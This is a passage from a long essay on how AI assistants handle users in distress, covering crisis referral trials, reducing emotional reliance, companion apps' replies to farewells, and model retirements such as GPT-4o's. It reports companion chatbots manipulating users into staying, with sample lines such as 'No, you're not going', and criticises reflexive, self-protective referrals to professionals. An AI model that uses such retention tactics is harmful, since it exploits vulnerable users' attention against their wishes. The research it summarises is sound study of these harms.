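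In 2017, Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of its app. A classifier later flagged posts by 1,580 of them as possible crises, with human moderators reviewing uncertain cases. In the company's tests, the classifier missed 36% of such posts.

All 1,580 saw a list of crisis services. The control group then carried on as usual, while the app asked the others how likely they were to use the list. Only 21.8% answered "very likely". The rest could choose from a menu of reasons for not wanting to:

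- 53.1% just wanted to chat.
- 42.5% did not want anyone to call the police.
- 30.7% felt that their thoughts were too intense.
- 19.7% did not trust professionals.
- 13.7% had no phone.

The app gave a short, sympathetic answer to each reason. For example, it told users who feared the police that helplines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

Several hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the people whose objections the app had addressed said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group. Most people did not answer, and if none of them had tried a service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%.

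The trial therefore suggests that answering objections helps, but the result relies on users' own reports, and one of the researchers co-founded Koko. Asking people how likely they were to seek help may itself have had an effect, since the control group did not get that question. Because both groups saw the list, the trial cannot show whether a list helps by itself. Some users might have found a helpline anyway.

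A later Dutch trial modelled on this one was less encouraging. Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the self-test for suicidal thoughts on the national suicide prevention helpline's website go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues randomly assigned 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and little wish to get in touch. Half received a message about their particular objection, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, and the others received the usual general advice.

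Among those who finished, 33.1% of the first group clicked the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the second, a difference that could easily be chance. The tailored message made people say they were slightly more likely to get in touch later, but the helpline is anonymous, so nobody could check whether they did.

Both groups had to say what was putting them off, then choose between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". About a third of each group chose the helpline, far more than the usual tenth. People who volunteer for a study may be more willing to seek help, which could explain some of this. A direct question and an easy link may also matter more than a clever answer. The most common objection was that their problems were not serious enough, although all of them had scored above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts.

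### Out of 1,000 users

The Koko results give a rough idea of what happens when software refers 1,000 people to a service. The lower figure in the table applies if no one who ignored the follow-up question tried a service. The higher one applies if they tried services at the same rate as those who answered.

| What the app did | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Showed a list of services | 161 | 398 |
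| Showed the list and addressed objections | 205 | 489 |

Addressing objections would lead another 44 to 91 of the 1,000 people to try a service. That gain is worth a few lines of text, especially for a company whose product makes such referrals every day. But even on the most optimistic estimate, more than half would still not try any service.

Fewer still would reach help, because a user would count as having tried a service even if they hung up while on hold or got through to a counsellor who was in a hurry. The number for today's chatbots could also be lower or higher than Koko's. In a separate survey, Koko's users were about 18 on average, and they had come to the app to talk to other people. An assistant that someone has talked to for months might be more persuasive than a menu, or it might be so comforting that they see no need to ring.

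### What a warm handoff adds

The clearest randomized comparison of cold and warm referrals concerns smoking. In *Ask-Advise-Connect* (2013), Vidrine and colleagues randomly assigned ten family clinics in one American city to one of two methods. In five clinics, staff gave smokers a card with the number of a telephone service that helps people quit. In the other five, staff sent the service the numbers of smokers who agreed, and the service called them within 48 hours. In the clinics that gave out cards, 0.6% of identified smokers enrolled in treatment, compared with 7.8% in the other five.

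The trial shows how much can depend on who places the phone call. The result may not fully apply to a suicidal person, who might be more eager for help than the average smoker or much more afraid of it. The clinics also had a service ready to call people back. A chatbot company would need a similar agreement with a helpline, and many helplines already struggle to answer their calls.

A warm handoff by an assistant could work in much the same way. The assistant would ask Ruth whether she wanted a counsellor to ring her, on what number, and how much of the conversation to pass on. She could approve a three-line summary, so she would not have to start by explaining her husband's death to a stranger. If she said no, she would still have the number to call herself. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT, which would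 make such a handoff possible before a crisis.

### Checking afterwards

Hospitals have tested the last step more thoroughly than technology companies have. In a San Francisco trial, Motto and Bostrom (2001) followed 843 people who had been hospitalized for being depressed or suicidal and had then refused or stopped further treatment. About half received short letters that expressed concern and asked for nothing, at least four times a year for five years. Significantly fewer people in this group died by suicide in the first two years, though the difference later faded.

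Fleischmann and colleagues (2008) studied 1,867 people in five countries who had attempted suicide. Some received a one-hour information session and nine brief phone calls or visits over 18 months, in addition to the usual treatment. After 18 months, 0.2% of this group had died by suicide, compared with 2.2% of those who received only the usual treatment. The difference is striking, but it is based on about 20 deaths, and the usual treatment in some of the hospitals was very limited.

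Other trials have had mixed results. Carter and colleagues (2005) sent Australians who had poisoned themselves eight postcards each over a year. The postcards did not clearly reduce the share of people who poisoned themselves again, but those who were sent them had about half as many repeat episodes as those who were not. *Peer-supported self-management for people discharged from a mental health crisis team* (Johnson, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) tested more intensive contact: up to ten meetings with someone who had recovered from mental illness. Within a year, 29% of the people offered these meetings returned to acute care, compared with 38% of those who were only sent a recovery workbook.

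In all these trials, the contact came from a person or an institution that had treated the patient. A message from a chatbot might not have the same effect, particularly if it looks like an attempt to win back a customer. The evidence better supports asking Ruth about a referral she has accepted. The assistant could say, "Would you like me to ask you next time whether you got through?" An assistant with memory could then ask when she next opens the app, without messaging her in between. Koko's follow-up question shows that software can do this, although 59% of users did not answer.

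If Ruth says that she rang and waited forty minutes, the assistant learns that the handoff failed and can suggest something else. At present, the company would record a referral and nobody would know that it had failed.

### Privacy and alerting other people

An assistant could close more of these gaps by alerting someone whenever a user seemed to be in danger, but many users would hate this. More than two in five of the reluctant Koko users feared a call to the police, and a chatbot that reported people automatically would confirm that fear. Some users would stop mentioning suicide to it, and then it could not even give them a crisis line number.

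OpenAI treats danger to others differently from danger to oneself. Its August 2025 post said that human reviewers look at conversations in which someone plans to harm another person, and may report an imminent threat to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. The distinction is reasonable because the possible victim of an attack has not agreed to the risk and may not know about it, while a suicidal user can still help decide who should be told. A visit from armed police can also endanger a person in despair.

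False alarms are another drawback. When Koko asked its 1,580 flagged users whether they were in a crisis, about a third said no. Roughly half of these said the classifier had made a mistake, and the others had been writing about someone else. If the app had texted these users' parents, it would have frightened some families needlessly and revealed a friend's secret to others. However, a "no" was not always true. Of the users who reported a mistake and later answered the follow-up, 40.7% had used a crisis service.

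Therapists may also break confidentiality to protect a client, but they know the client and can usually repair the damage at later sessions. An assistant usually lacks both advantages, so the threshold for alerting someone without the user's consent should be higher, and a person should decide whether to do it.

Getting the user's agreement in advance, as Trusted Contact does, avoids much of the conflict, but users have to find the feature in their settings, and few will look for it when they feel well. It might be better for the assistant to mention in the second or third personal conversation that Ruth can choose someone to be told if she is ever in danger. If she says no, the assistant should not bring it up again every week.

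### Does routine referral protect the company?

Suggesting that a user see a professional costs a company almost nothing and gives its lawyers something to cite. OpenAI's lawyers cited such suggestions in the Raine case, and critics can fairly ask whether the hundredth one was meant to help Adam Raine or to protect the company.

Anthropic has raised a similar concern in the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how it wants its model, Claude, to behave. It decided against training Claude to rigidly follow rules such as "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". It worries that if Claude applied this rule even when it did the person no good, Claude might come to see itself as caring more about "covering myself" than about the person it is talking to, and that this could affect its behaviour in other conversations.

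Anthropic gives no experimental evidence about this rule, but the idea is plausible, since researchers have found in other settings that narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly. Even if the idea is wrong, a simpler objection to the rule remains. If the assistant suggests grief counselling every time Ruth mentions her husband, she will learn to skip the suggestion, and she may skip it when she needs it.

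Referrals can also do harm. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that a chatbot that withdraws when someone reveals suicidal thoughts may discourage them from seeking help again, or leave them feeling dismissed or abandoned. In Crisis Now, the psychiatrist John Torous once summed up the typical reply to someone in crisis as "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else." Most of the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested no longer respond this way.

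Referral is still right when someone's life may be at risk. Under the constitution, Claude should always be willing to point a user to emergency services then, even if the business that built the product has told it to stick to another subject. A user can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, but only while there are no signs of risk. This division seems right. On an ordinary night, the assistant should mention a professional when it can say what that person would do for Ruth that it cannot. When she may be in danger, it should give her the number even if she has heard it before, and ask what has stopped her from using it.

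To show that its referrals serve users, a company could publish how many people reached help. Koko was able to ask people whether they had in 2017. California will require companies to report only how many referrals they make.

### When there is nobody to refer to

If a user came to the assistant because they couldn't afford a therapist or get an appointment, advising them to see one doesn't help and shows that the assistant hasn't understood their situation. Crisis lines are usually free, but they are meant for emergencies.

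The assistant should first ask what the user has already tried. If Ruth says that the local clinic has closed its waiting list, the assistant should accept this and look for less obvious options. Her doctor might be able to treat her sleep, a hospice may run a free group for widows, and the clinic may keep a separate list of people who can come at short notice. The assistant should check that a service exists and is open before naming it, since Ruth could stop looking for help if she calls a number that no longer works.

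If nothing suitable is available, the assistant should say so. It might tell the user, "I can't find a counsellor near you who has space before March. It's worth joining the waiting list now, and you can keep talking to me in the meantime." The assistant and the user should also agree on what the user will do if things get worse before then, including whom they would ring and at what point.

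## Reducing a user's reliance and letting the user leave

Someone who talks to an assistant while waiting for other help may come to prefer the assistant. A user who reaches the top of a counsellor's waiting list, for example, might no longer want the appointment. The assistant's developer has to decide whether the model should try to weaken that attachment, and how it should respond when the user wants to leave.

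### A month with a warmer or colder model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied how attachment grows by varying how strongly one model sought a relationship with its users. The researchers used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to or subtracted from the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model. Adding the vector made the model joke, express emotions, claim experiences of its own and show a friendly interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can talk a model out of following one, and the vector was much harder to override in the researchers' checks.

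The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults who matched the census in age, gender and race. Each talked to one of five versions of the model, from very cold to very warm, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal topics or UK policy, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. About nine in ten participants finished the trial.

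Every Friday, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with the sentence "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This rating, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, was about six points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It also rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so they may have been reacting to that loss rather than growing steadily more attached.

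Attachment peaked when Kirk and colleagues added the vector at half strength. It was lower at full strength, the warmest setting, perhaps because too much emotion from a machine puts people off. They also compared their versions of Llama with 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model was about as warm as Llama with the vector at 0.28 of full strength, more than halfway to the half-strength setting that produced the most attachment.

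Memory made little difference to attachment, although participants noticed it. What people discussed mattered more. After one week, those who discussed personal topics scored 7.2 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, and after four weeks they scored 10.1 points higher.

After a month, the warm versions had not measurably improved participants' emotional health or social lives compared with the cold ones. They lifted people's mood slightly more right after a conversation, but this effect faded over the weeks. People who discussed personal topics ended the month with marginally worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the people who discussed personal topics were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, so the personal conversations may have been less helpful than the policy debates rather than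 harmful. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people between those two groups.

Participants also found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more over time while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependency. The classification counted any rise or fall in the scores, however small, so it would include people whose feelings had hardly changed. Even so, the pattern was about 9 percentage points more common among people who discussed personal topics with a warm version than among those who discussed policy with a cold one.

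On the last day, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing immediately. 44% said goodbye, though it took extra time for no extra pay. Their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left without a goodbye. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative towards the AI afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for any other version. The trial ended there, so it did not measure whether anyone was still sad a week later.

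### What companies ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) says that Claude should not foster reliance on itself when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

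OpenAI's guidance is similar. In its sample conversation, a user tells ChatGPT that they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them, says it is "here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and asks what makes talking to it easier. The question is the most useful part of the reply, because a user whose friends interrupt needs different help from one who is ashamed of something. But ChatGPT also says "I can be here anytime", which advertises the constant availability that makes people rely on an assistant.

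OpenAI has stricter rules for teenagers. According to *GPT-5.6* (2026), its safety report on two models released that August, the company trains them not to engage in romantic roleplay with users under 18 or present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. If a teenager seems to need more support, the models should encourage them to talk to a parent, teacher or other trusted person.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also commits to optimising ChatGPT's replies for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI describes it as partly a target and does not claim that its models already meet it perfectly.

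### What the test scores measure

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 complied with its guidance on emotional reliance in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, compared with 50% for the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), other language models graded the replies by checking for anything that OpenAI's policy on unhealthy dependence disallows. OpenAI built the test around cases its models had handled badly, so the 50% does not mean that half of ChatGPT's ordinary replies to attached users broke the policy.

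In a review of 507 cases, clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o, a smaller improvement than the drop of about 95% in failures implied by the automated scores. Part of the gap may come from the choice of older model, since the automated test compared two versions of GPT-5. The clinicians may also have objected to things the automated graders were not checking for. Clinicians sometimes disagreed with each other too, with two reaching the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time across OpenAI's reviews of sensitive conversations.

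By August 2026, OpenAI was using a harder test, in which simulated users try to get the model to break the policy over a long conversation. Two new models followed the policy in 96.1% and 96.5% of their replies. Since the score counts replies rather than conversations, a long conversation could still contain several replies that break the policy. In a separate test with difficult examples involving teenagers, the two models scored 92.1% and 92.7%.

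None of these scores is evidence that users benefit. A lonely man could receive a fully compliant reply about the value of friendship every evening and still have no friends. He might also learn to stop mentioning his loneliness, which would make later conversations look healthier. To find out whether the guidance helps, OpenAI would have to follow users, as Kirk and colleagues did, and ask whether they feel less lonely and see other people more often.

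### How a wind-down could work

An assistant can limit reliance most gently by being less intimate from the start. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants rated the cold versions just as helpful as the warm ones and found them more engaging as the weeks went by. A company could therefore stop its assistant from inventing experiences and declaring affection without making it less useful. It should do this for new users first, because someone who is already attached may feel a sudden change of tone as a loss.

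If a user already relies heavily on the assistant, a wind-down could follow Kelly and colleagues' "scaffold then fade" approach, with the user setting the pace. Its benefits are unproven, so a company should treat any detailed version as an experiment. One version has four steps.

To reduce a user's reliance, the assistant first describes the pattern and asks what the user thinks of it, for example, "We've talked most nights since June, usually quite late. Is that working for you?" It should not call the user "dependent", because that sounds like a diagnosis. It should raise the subject at a calm moment, because someone who has just written about a panic attack could take the question as a complaint. An assistant's memory is incomplete, so it should give the user a chance to correct its description.

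The next step is for the user to practise the skills they have relied on the assistant for, which first requires finding out what they use the conversations for. One person might use them to calm down before bed, and another to decide whether a friend's message was rude. The second person could write down their own interpretation before asking for the assistant's. After a few weeks, they might ask only about messages that still puzzle them the next day.

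Some needs call for another person rather than a coping skill. In these cases, the assistant can help the user choose someone, work out what to ask for and rehearse the first sentence. For example, a brother can act more easily on "Could you ring me on Thursday evenings for a while?" than on "I've been lonely." The assistant should also discuss what the user will do if the person says no.

The user spaces out the conversations only once something else has started to replace them. They might choose two evenings a week without the assistant, then three. Unlike the scheduled helpline calls that Helen Timson turned down, this plan can change on a bad night. If the user writes on one of those evenings, the assistant should simply reply rather than lock them out or remind them of the plan.

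The assistant and the user should then check whether the plan is helping. The assistant can ask how the user is sleeping and whether the calls with their brother are still happening. These are better measures than the number of conversations, because a user who talks to the assistant less may have moved to another company's chatbot or be lying awake with nobody to talk to. If things have got worse, the user and the assistant can go back to talking every night.

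### When is it justified?

A good first test, from Askell and colleagues, is whether the person would, on reflection, endorse their reliance. A retired man who talks to an assistant about history every evening, and is glad he does, passes easily. A student who keeps cancelling on her friends to talk to a companion app, and hates herself for it afterwards, does not. The simplest way to apply the test is to ask the user, provided the assistant would accept either answer.

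Asking users whether they endorse their reliance may not settle the matter, because using an AI companion can change what people want. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a warm version of the AI raised people's inclination to seek AI companionship in future by nearly six points out of 100 compared with a cold version. Someone who endorses their reliance after a year might have been dismayed by the prospect at the start. The company also gains if the user says yes, so it has a reason to word the question to encourage that answer.

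For this reason, the assistant should also consider the rest of the user's life. If the retired man mentions that he has stopped going to his chess club because it clashes with their evening chats, the assistant can point this out and ask whether he minds. If he doesn't, the decision is his. But if the chats harm somebody else, such as a child who goes without supper while a parent talks to the assistant, it should be blunter about the harm, even if the parent is content.

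A critic could object that this is paternalistic. Nobody tells a woman who phones her sister every night to call less often, and an adult may reasonably prefer a chatbot to dull company. The constitution lists paternalism and moralising among the things people find disrespectful. The objection is stronger because no trial in this account shows that lonely people do better when they use chatbots less. Kirk and colleagues found neither a benefit nor clear harm from a month of warm conversation.

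The objection rules out imposing a wind-down, at least on adults whose reliance harms nobody else, but it is much weaker against offering one. A sister would probably ask at some point whether the nightly calls were helping, and unlike a company, she earns no subscription fees from them. If the user declines, the assistant should drop the subject unless something important changes, because repeating the offer every week would put pressure on the user.

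### People who have nobody else

A user might be caring for his wife, who has dementia, and rarely be able to leave the house. His friends stopped visiting two years ago, and he talks to an assistant after she falls asleep. If the assistant reminds him that he deserves human connection, as OpenAI's sample reply does, it tells him something he knows and cannot act on. If it also starts to withdraw, he loses his only conversation of the day.

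The order of the steps matters most for people like him. The assistant could help him look for a carers' group that meets by telephone, or ask whether a neighbour could sit with his wife for an hour. If these attempts fail, the assistant should not try to reduce his reliance on it. He might also prefer the assistant to a weekly call with a stranger, and he is entitled to that preference.

Some users have nobody else to talk to partly because of the assistant. A user who says she has no friends may have stopped answering her friends' messages when she began talking to a companion app. The assistant can find out by asking when she last spoke to someone she liked and what happened afterwards. If her friends are still trying to reach her, a short apology that she writes with the assistant's help might be enough to revive the friendships.

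### Ruth's evenings

The fact that Ruth talks to the assistant every night isn't by itself a reason to wind the conversations down, since she is otherwise managing and her husband died only recently. It is more worrying that she has told nobody else about the quarrel. On a quiet evening, the assistant could mention that they usually talk around eleven and ask whether she would like anything about that to change.

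Ruth might reply that the conversations get her through the worst hour of the day and that she is content with them. The assistant should accept this. It can still take an interest in her sister when Ruth mentions her, but it has no reason to try to reduce Ruth's reliance on it.

Suppose Ruth says instead that she wishes she could tell her sister about the quarrel but never knows how to begin. This gives her and the assistant a purpose that she chose. She mostly writes at eleven because she replays the quarrel as soon as she lies down. For the first fortnight, before opening the app, she tries writing down what she keeps replaying, and on some nights this is enough.

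Ruth also practises how to start the conversation with her sister: "There's something about the week before he died that I haven't told anyone." The assistant asks what she is afraid her sister will say, and they work out how Ruth could respond. It doesn't promise that the conversation will go well. If her sister changes the subject, Ruth can talk to the assistant that night about what to do next.

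If the sisters start speaking on Sundays and Wednesdays, Ruth might stop using the assistant on those two nights. If she does write at two o'clock one Wednesday morning, it answers as it always has. She may want to talk every night again around the anniversary of the death, and this would not mean the plan had failed.

### When the user says goodbye

Users can also leave on their own, and some say goodbye first. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three chatbot datasets. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so users who say goodbye tend to be more engaged. A company that earns money from their attention can detect the farewell and try to delay them.

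The researchers audited six popular companion apps to see how often this happens. The language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers repeated this 200 times for each app, and two of them judged the 1,200 replies.

Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, had no manipulative replies. Including it lowers the overall rate to 31%.

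The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The 37.4% therefore includes some fairly mild replies, such as "You're leaving already?" But in about 50 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps, the chatbot wrote as though it could physically stop the user or as though the user needed its permission to go. The audit can't show whether a company intended this. Users create the characters on some of the apps, so a user may have written a character to be possessive.

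### What the tactics do to people

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each participant chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye when told to, and received either a neutral reply or one of the manipulative ones. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange that ended with one of the same tactics or a neutral reply, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

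| Reply to the farewell | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time before leaving | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 60 |
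| Something to miss | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 74 |

The percentages in the audit add up to more than 100%, even without the 3.2% of replies that ignored the farewell, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic. The later experiment used a plainer neutral reply, "Okay. That's all for now."

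All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The most effective was hinting that the chatbot had something more to tell them, after which participants sent an average of 3.6 more messages, compared with 0.23 after the neutral goodbye. They stayed only 82 seconds longer on average. A single delay of that length hardly matters, but it might if it happens every night to someone trying to put down her phone and sleep.

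The hint kept people in the conversation by making them curious, and the more forceful tactics did so partly by making them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment was not the reason they stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written again after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the participant was polite, including one who offered to come back after eight that evening.

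These participants had talked to the chatbot for only fifteen minutes, and they said goodbye because the experiment required it. Another experiment found that the hint worked just as well after five minutes as after fifteen, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a bond. Guilt played no detectable part in these short chats, but it might play a larger one for someone who has confided in a companion for months and is told that it exists only for them.

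Companies have little commercial reason to give up the hint, which is the most effective tactic. Neglect and restraint made people much more likely to say they would stop using the app. The hint did not, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. Customer complaints might therefore lead companies to drop the crudest replies but keep the hint. This is an argument for a rule like China's, which already forbids providers from obstructing users who want to leave.

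### A good reply to a goodbye

When Ruth writes that she is going to bed, the assistant could reply, "Good night, Ruth. I hope you sleep." It should not add a question or a new subject, because she would then have to ignore it or stay. It also should not claim that it will miss her. The reply can still be kind. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the coldest version of the AI was the most likely to leave people feeling worse about it after a goodbye.

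Sometimes the assistant does have something important to add. If Ruth mentioned earlier that she was about to take a sleeping tablet after two glasses of wine, it should warn her in the same message that the combination can be dangerous, instead of saying there is one more thing she ought to know and waiting for her to ask.

A goodbye can also be a sign of suicide risk. If someone has written about feeling hopeless all week and then sends "Goodbye, and thank you for everything", the assistant should ask directly whether they are thinking of ending their life. Any rule against obstructing an exit should allow this question, because it delays the user's departure for their sake rather than the company's.

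If Ruth writes that she is managing better and doesn't expect to come back, the assistant can tell her, like a therapist at the end of treatment, that she is welcome to get in touch again. It might reply, "I'm glad. Telling your sister took courage. You can write again if you ever want to, and you can use the settings to save or delete what I've stored about your husband." The company should not send her messages asking her to return.

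## Endings imposed by the company

When a company closes an app or replaces a model, users lose it on a date they did not choose, often while they still want it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists this vulnerability as a potentially harmful trait, along with the lack of any natural end to the relationship. The two make a bad combination because nothing in the conversations suggests that they might stop until the company stops them.

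### The main cases

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on it. Replika's maker, Luka, then removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without warning. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes how companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject", and how Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka restored access to the feature for people who had signed up before 1 February.

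The companion app Soulmate closed at the end of September 2023, about a week after its users learned of the plan. Some held digital funerals. Woebot, a scripted therapy chatbot, shut down on 30 June 2025, after its maker announced the closure. Its founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorisation.

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day, and later to less. Despite this gradual reduction, several users described the ban as "absolute hell".

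OpenAI ended access to GPT-4o twice (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised plenty of notice before any future retirement. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice.

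OpenAI said at the time that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Most users could not choose it, because it was available only to subscribers. Even so, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is several hundred thousand people.

### What Replika users expected to mourn

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that their Replika had ceased to exist, and then to imagine the same of a pet and of several favourite products. On a scale from 0 to 100, expected mourning averaged 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Replika scored higher than every other product. Expected disappointment was about 75 for both Replika and a favourite app, so these users evidently distinguished between being let down by a product and grieving for it.

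The study recruited people through Replika's official Reddit and Discord channels, and about half of them regarded their Replika as a partner. Participants were also predicting how they would feel, so the result may not apply to someone like Ruth, who uses a general-purpose assistant. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships, whereas Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone but a close family member.

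The 2023 update showed how some users reacted to an actual loss. De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums. The forums had about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the change, and 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day afterwards. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it fell by one point in the same weeks of 2022.

The comparison with 2022 makes a seasonal dip an unlikely explanation. But the forums had about four times as many posts a day after the change, and many of those may have come from people who seldom posted when they were content. Part of the increase could therefore reflect a change in who was posting.

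De Freitas also describes a comparison between the change to Replika and the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Both led to a backlash, but posts about Replika were sadder and contained more signs of poor mental health. This fits the idea that people usually lose less when a general-purpose assistant changes, though some may lose just as much.

### When a loss seems reversible

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) is the largest study of these endings. The researchers, at the MIT Media Lab, collected 830,448 posts from five Reddit communities and had 307,717 left after removing deleted and empty ones. They read a random sample of 500, of which 50 were about losing or ending a connection to an AI. A language model then searched the whole collection and flagged 86,551 posts.

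That total overstates the number of such posts. When the researchers checked the model against the 500 posts they had read, 27 of the 68 it flagged were about something else. If 10% of all the posts concerned an ending, as in the random sample, the true number would be about 31,000. The main findings come from a close reading of about 800 posts.

People reacted very differently to similar changes, depending partly on whether they thought the loss was final. Those who thought they could undo the loss kept trying to, for example by copying old conversations into a new model. One wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain." Those who saw the loss as final more often looked back on the relationship and moved on.

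Many users thought of the companion as separate from the company's software, so they believed it still existed behind an update or a filter, which gave them a reason to keep trying to rescue it. A company can make the confusion worse by leaving the name and chat history in place when it changes the model.

People who had ended the relationship themselves showed more signs of closure. One had agreed on strict rules with another AI assistant, including no last message and no replacement character. But choosing to leave could still be painful. A married man was spending more and more time role-playing in an app as a prince protected by a female knight, so he deleted it. He wrote that he now felt empty.

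These patterns do not prove that finality or choice brings closure. People who decide to leave are probably readier to leave than people whose companion disappears. Part of the pattern also comes from how users post, since someone who asks a forum for technical help will naturally sound as if they believe a repair is possible. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that they saw each user at only one moment and could not follow their recovery.

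### The #Keep4o protests

Three studies examine what people posted about losing GPT-4o. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 31% mentioned the model's style or the quality of its answers. Posts in the first group make up less than 15% of those clear enough to classify, because most gave no reason.

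In posts that made a demand, users asked OpenAI to explain or take responsibility for its decisions slightly more often (46%) than they asked for access to GPT-4o (42%). Only about 1% of these posts requested compensation or a similar remedy. A language model classified the posts, and Wu has so far published only preliminary checks of its accuracy.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

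Lai also found that losing the choice of model angered people in its own right. Among 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the others. The sample is small, and people who write about coercion may be more likely to write about rights anyway. Still, the finding suggests that OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger by not removing GPT-4o on the day it launched GPT-5.

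*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from the first two days. 78% of the Japanese posts expressed attachment, against 38% of the English ones, which contained more jokes and insults. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others, but it could equally come from differences in who uses these platforms in each language.

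### Were GPT-4o's successors less empathetic?

Many protesters wrote that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman tested this claim in the same study that compared how well the models detected crises. The average empathy scores were 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The study is reasonable evidence against the claim that newer models respond less sympathetically to distress in general, but weaker evidence about what the protesters had lost. Most of the scores were close to the top of the scale, where an automated judge may miss differences that a regular user would notice. The judge was also the researchers' own commercial product, and no clinician checked its scores. The test used a bare version of each model, without the memories and habits that built up over months in ChatGPT.

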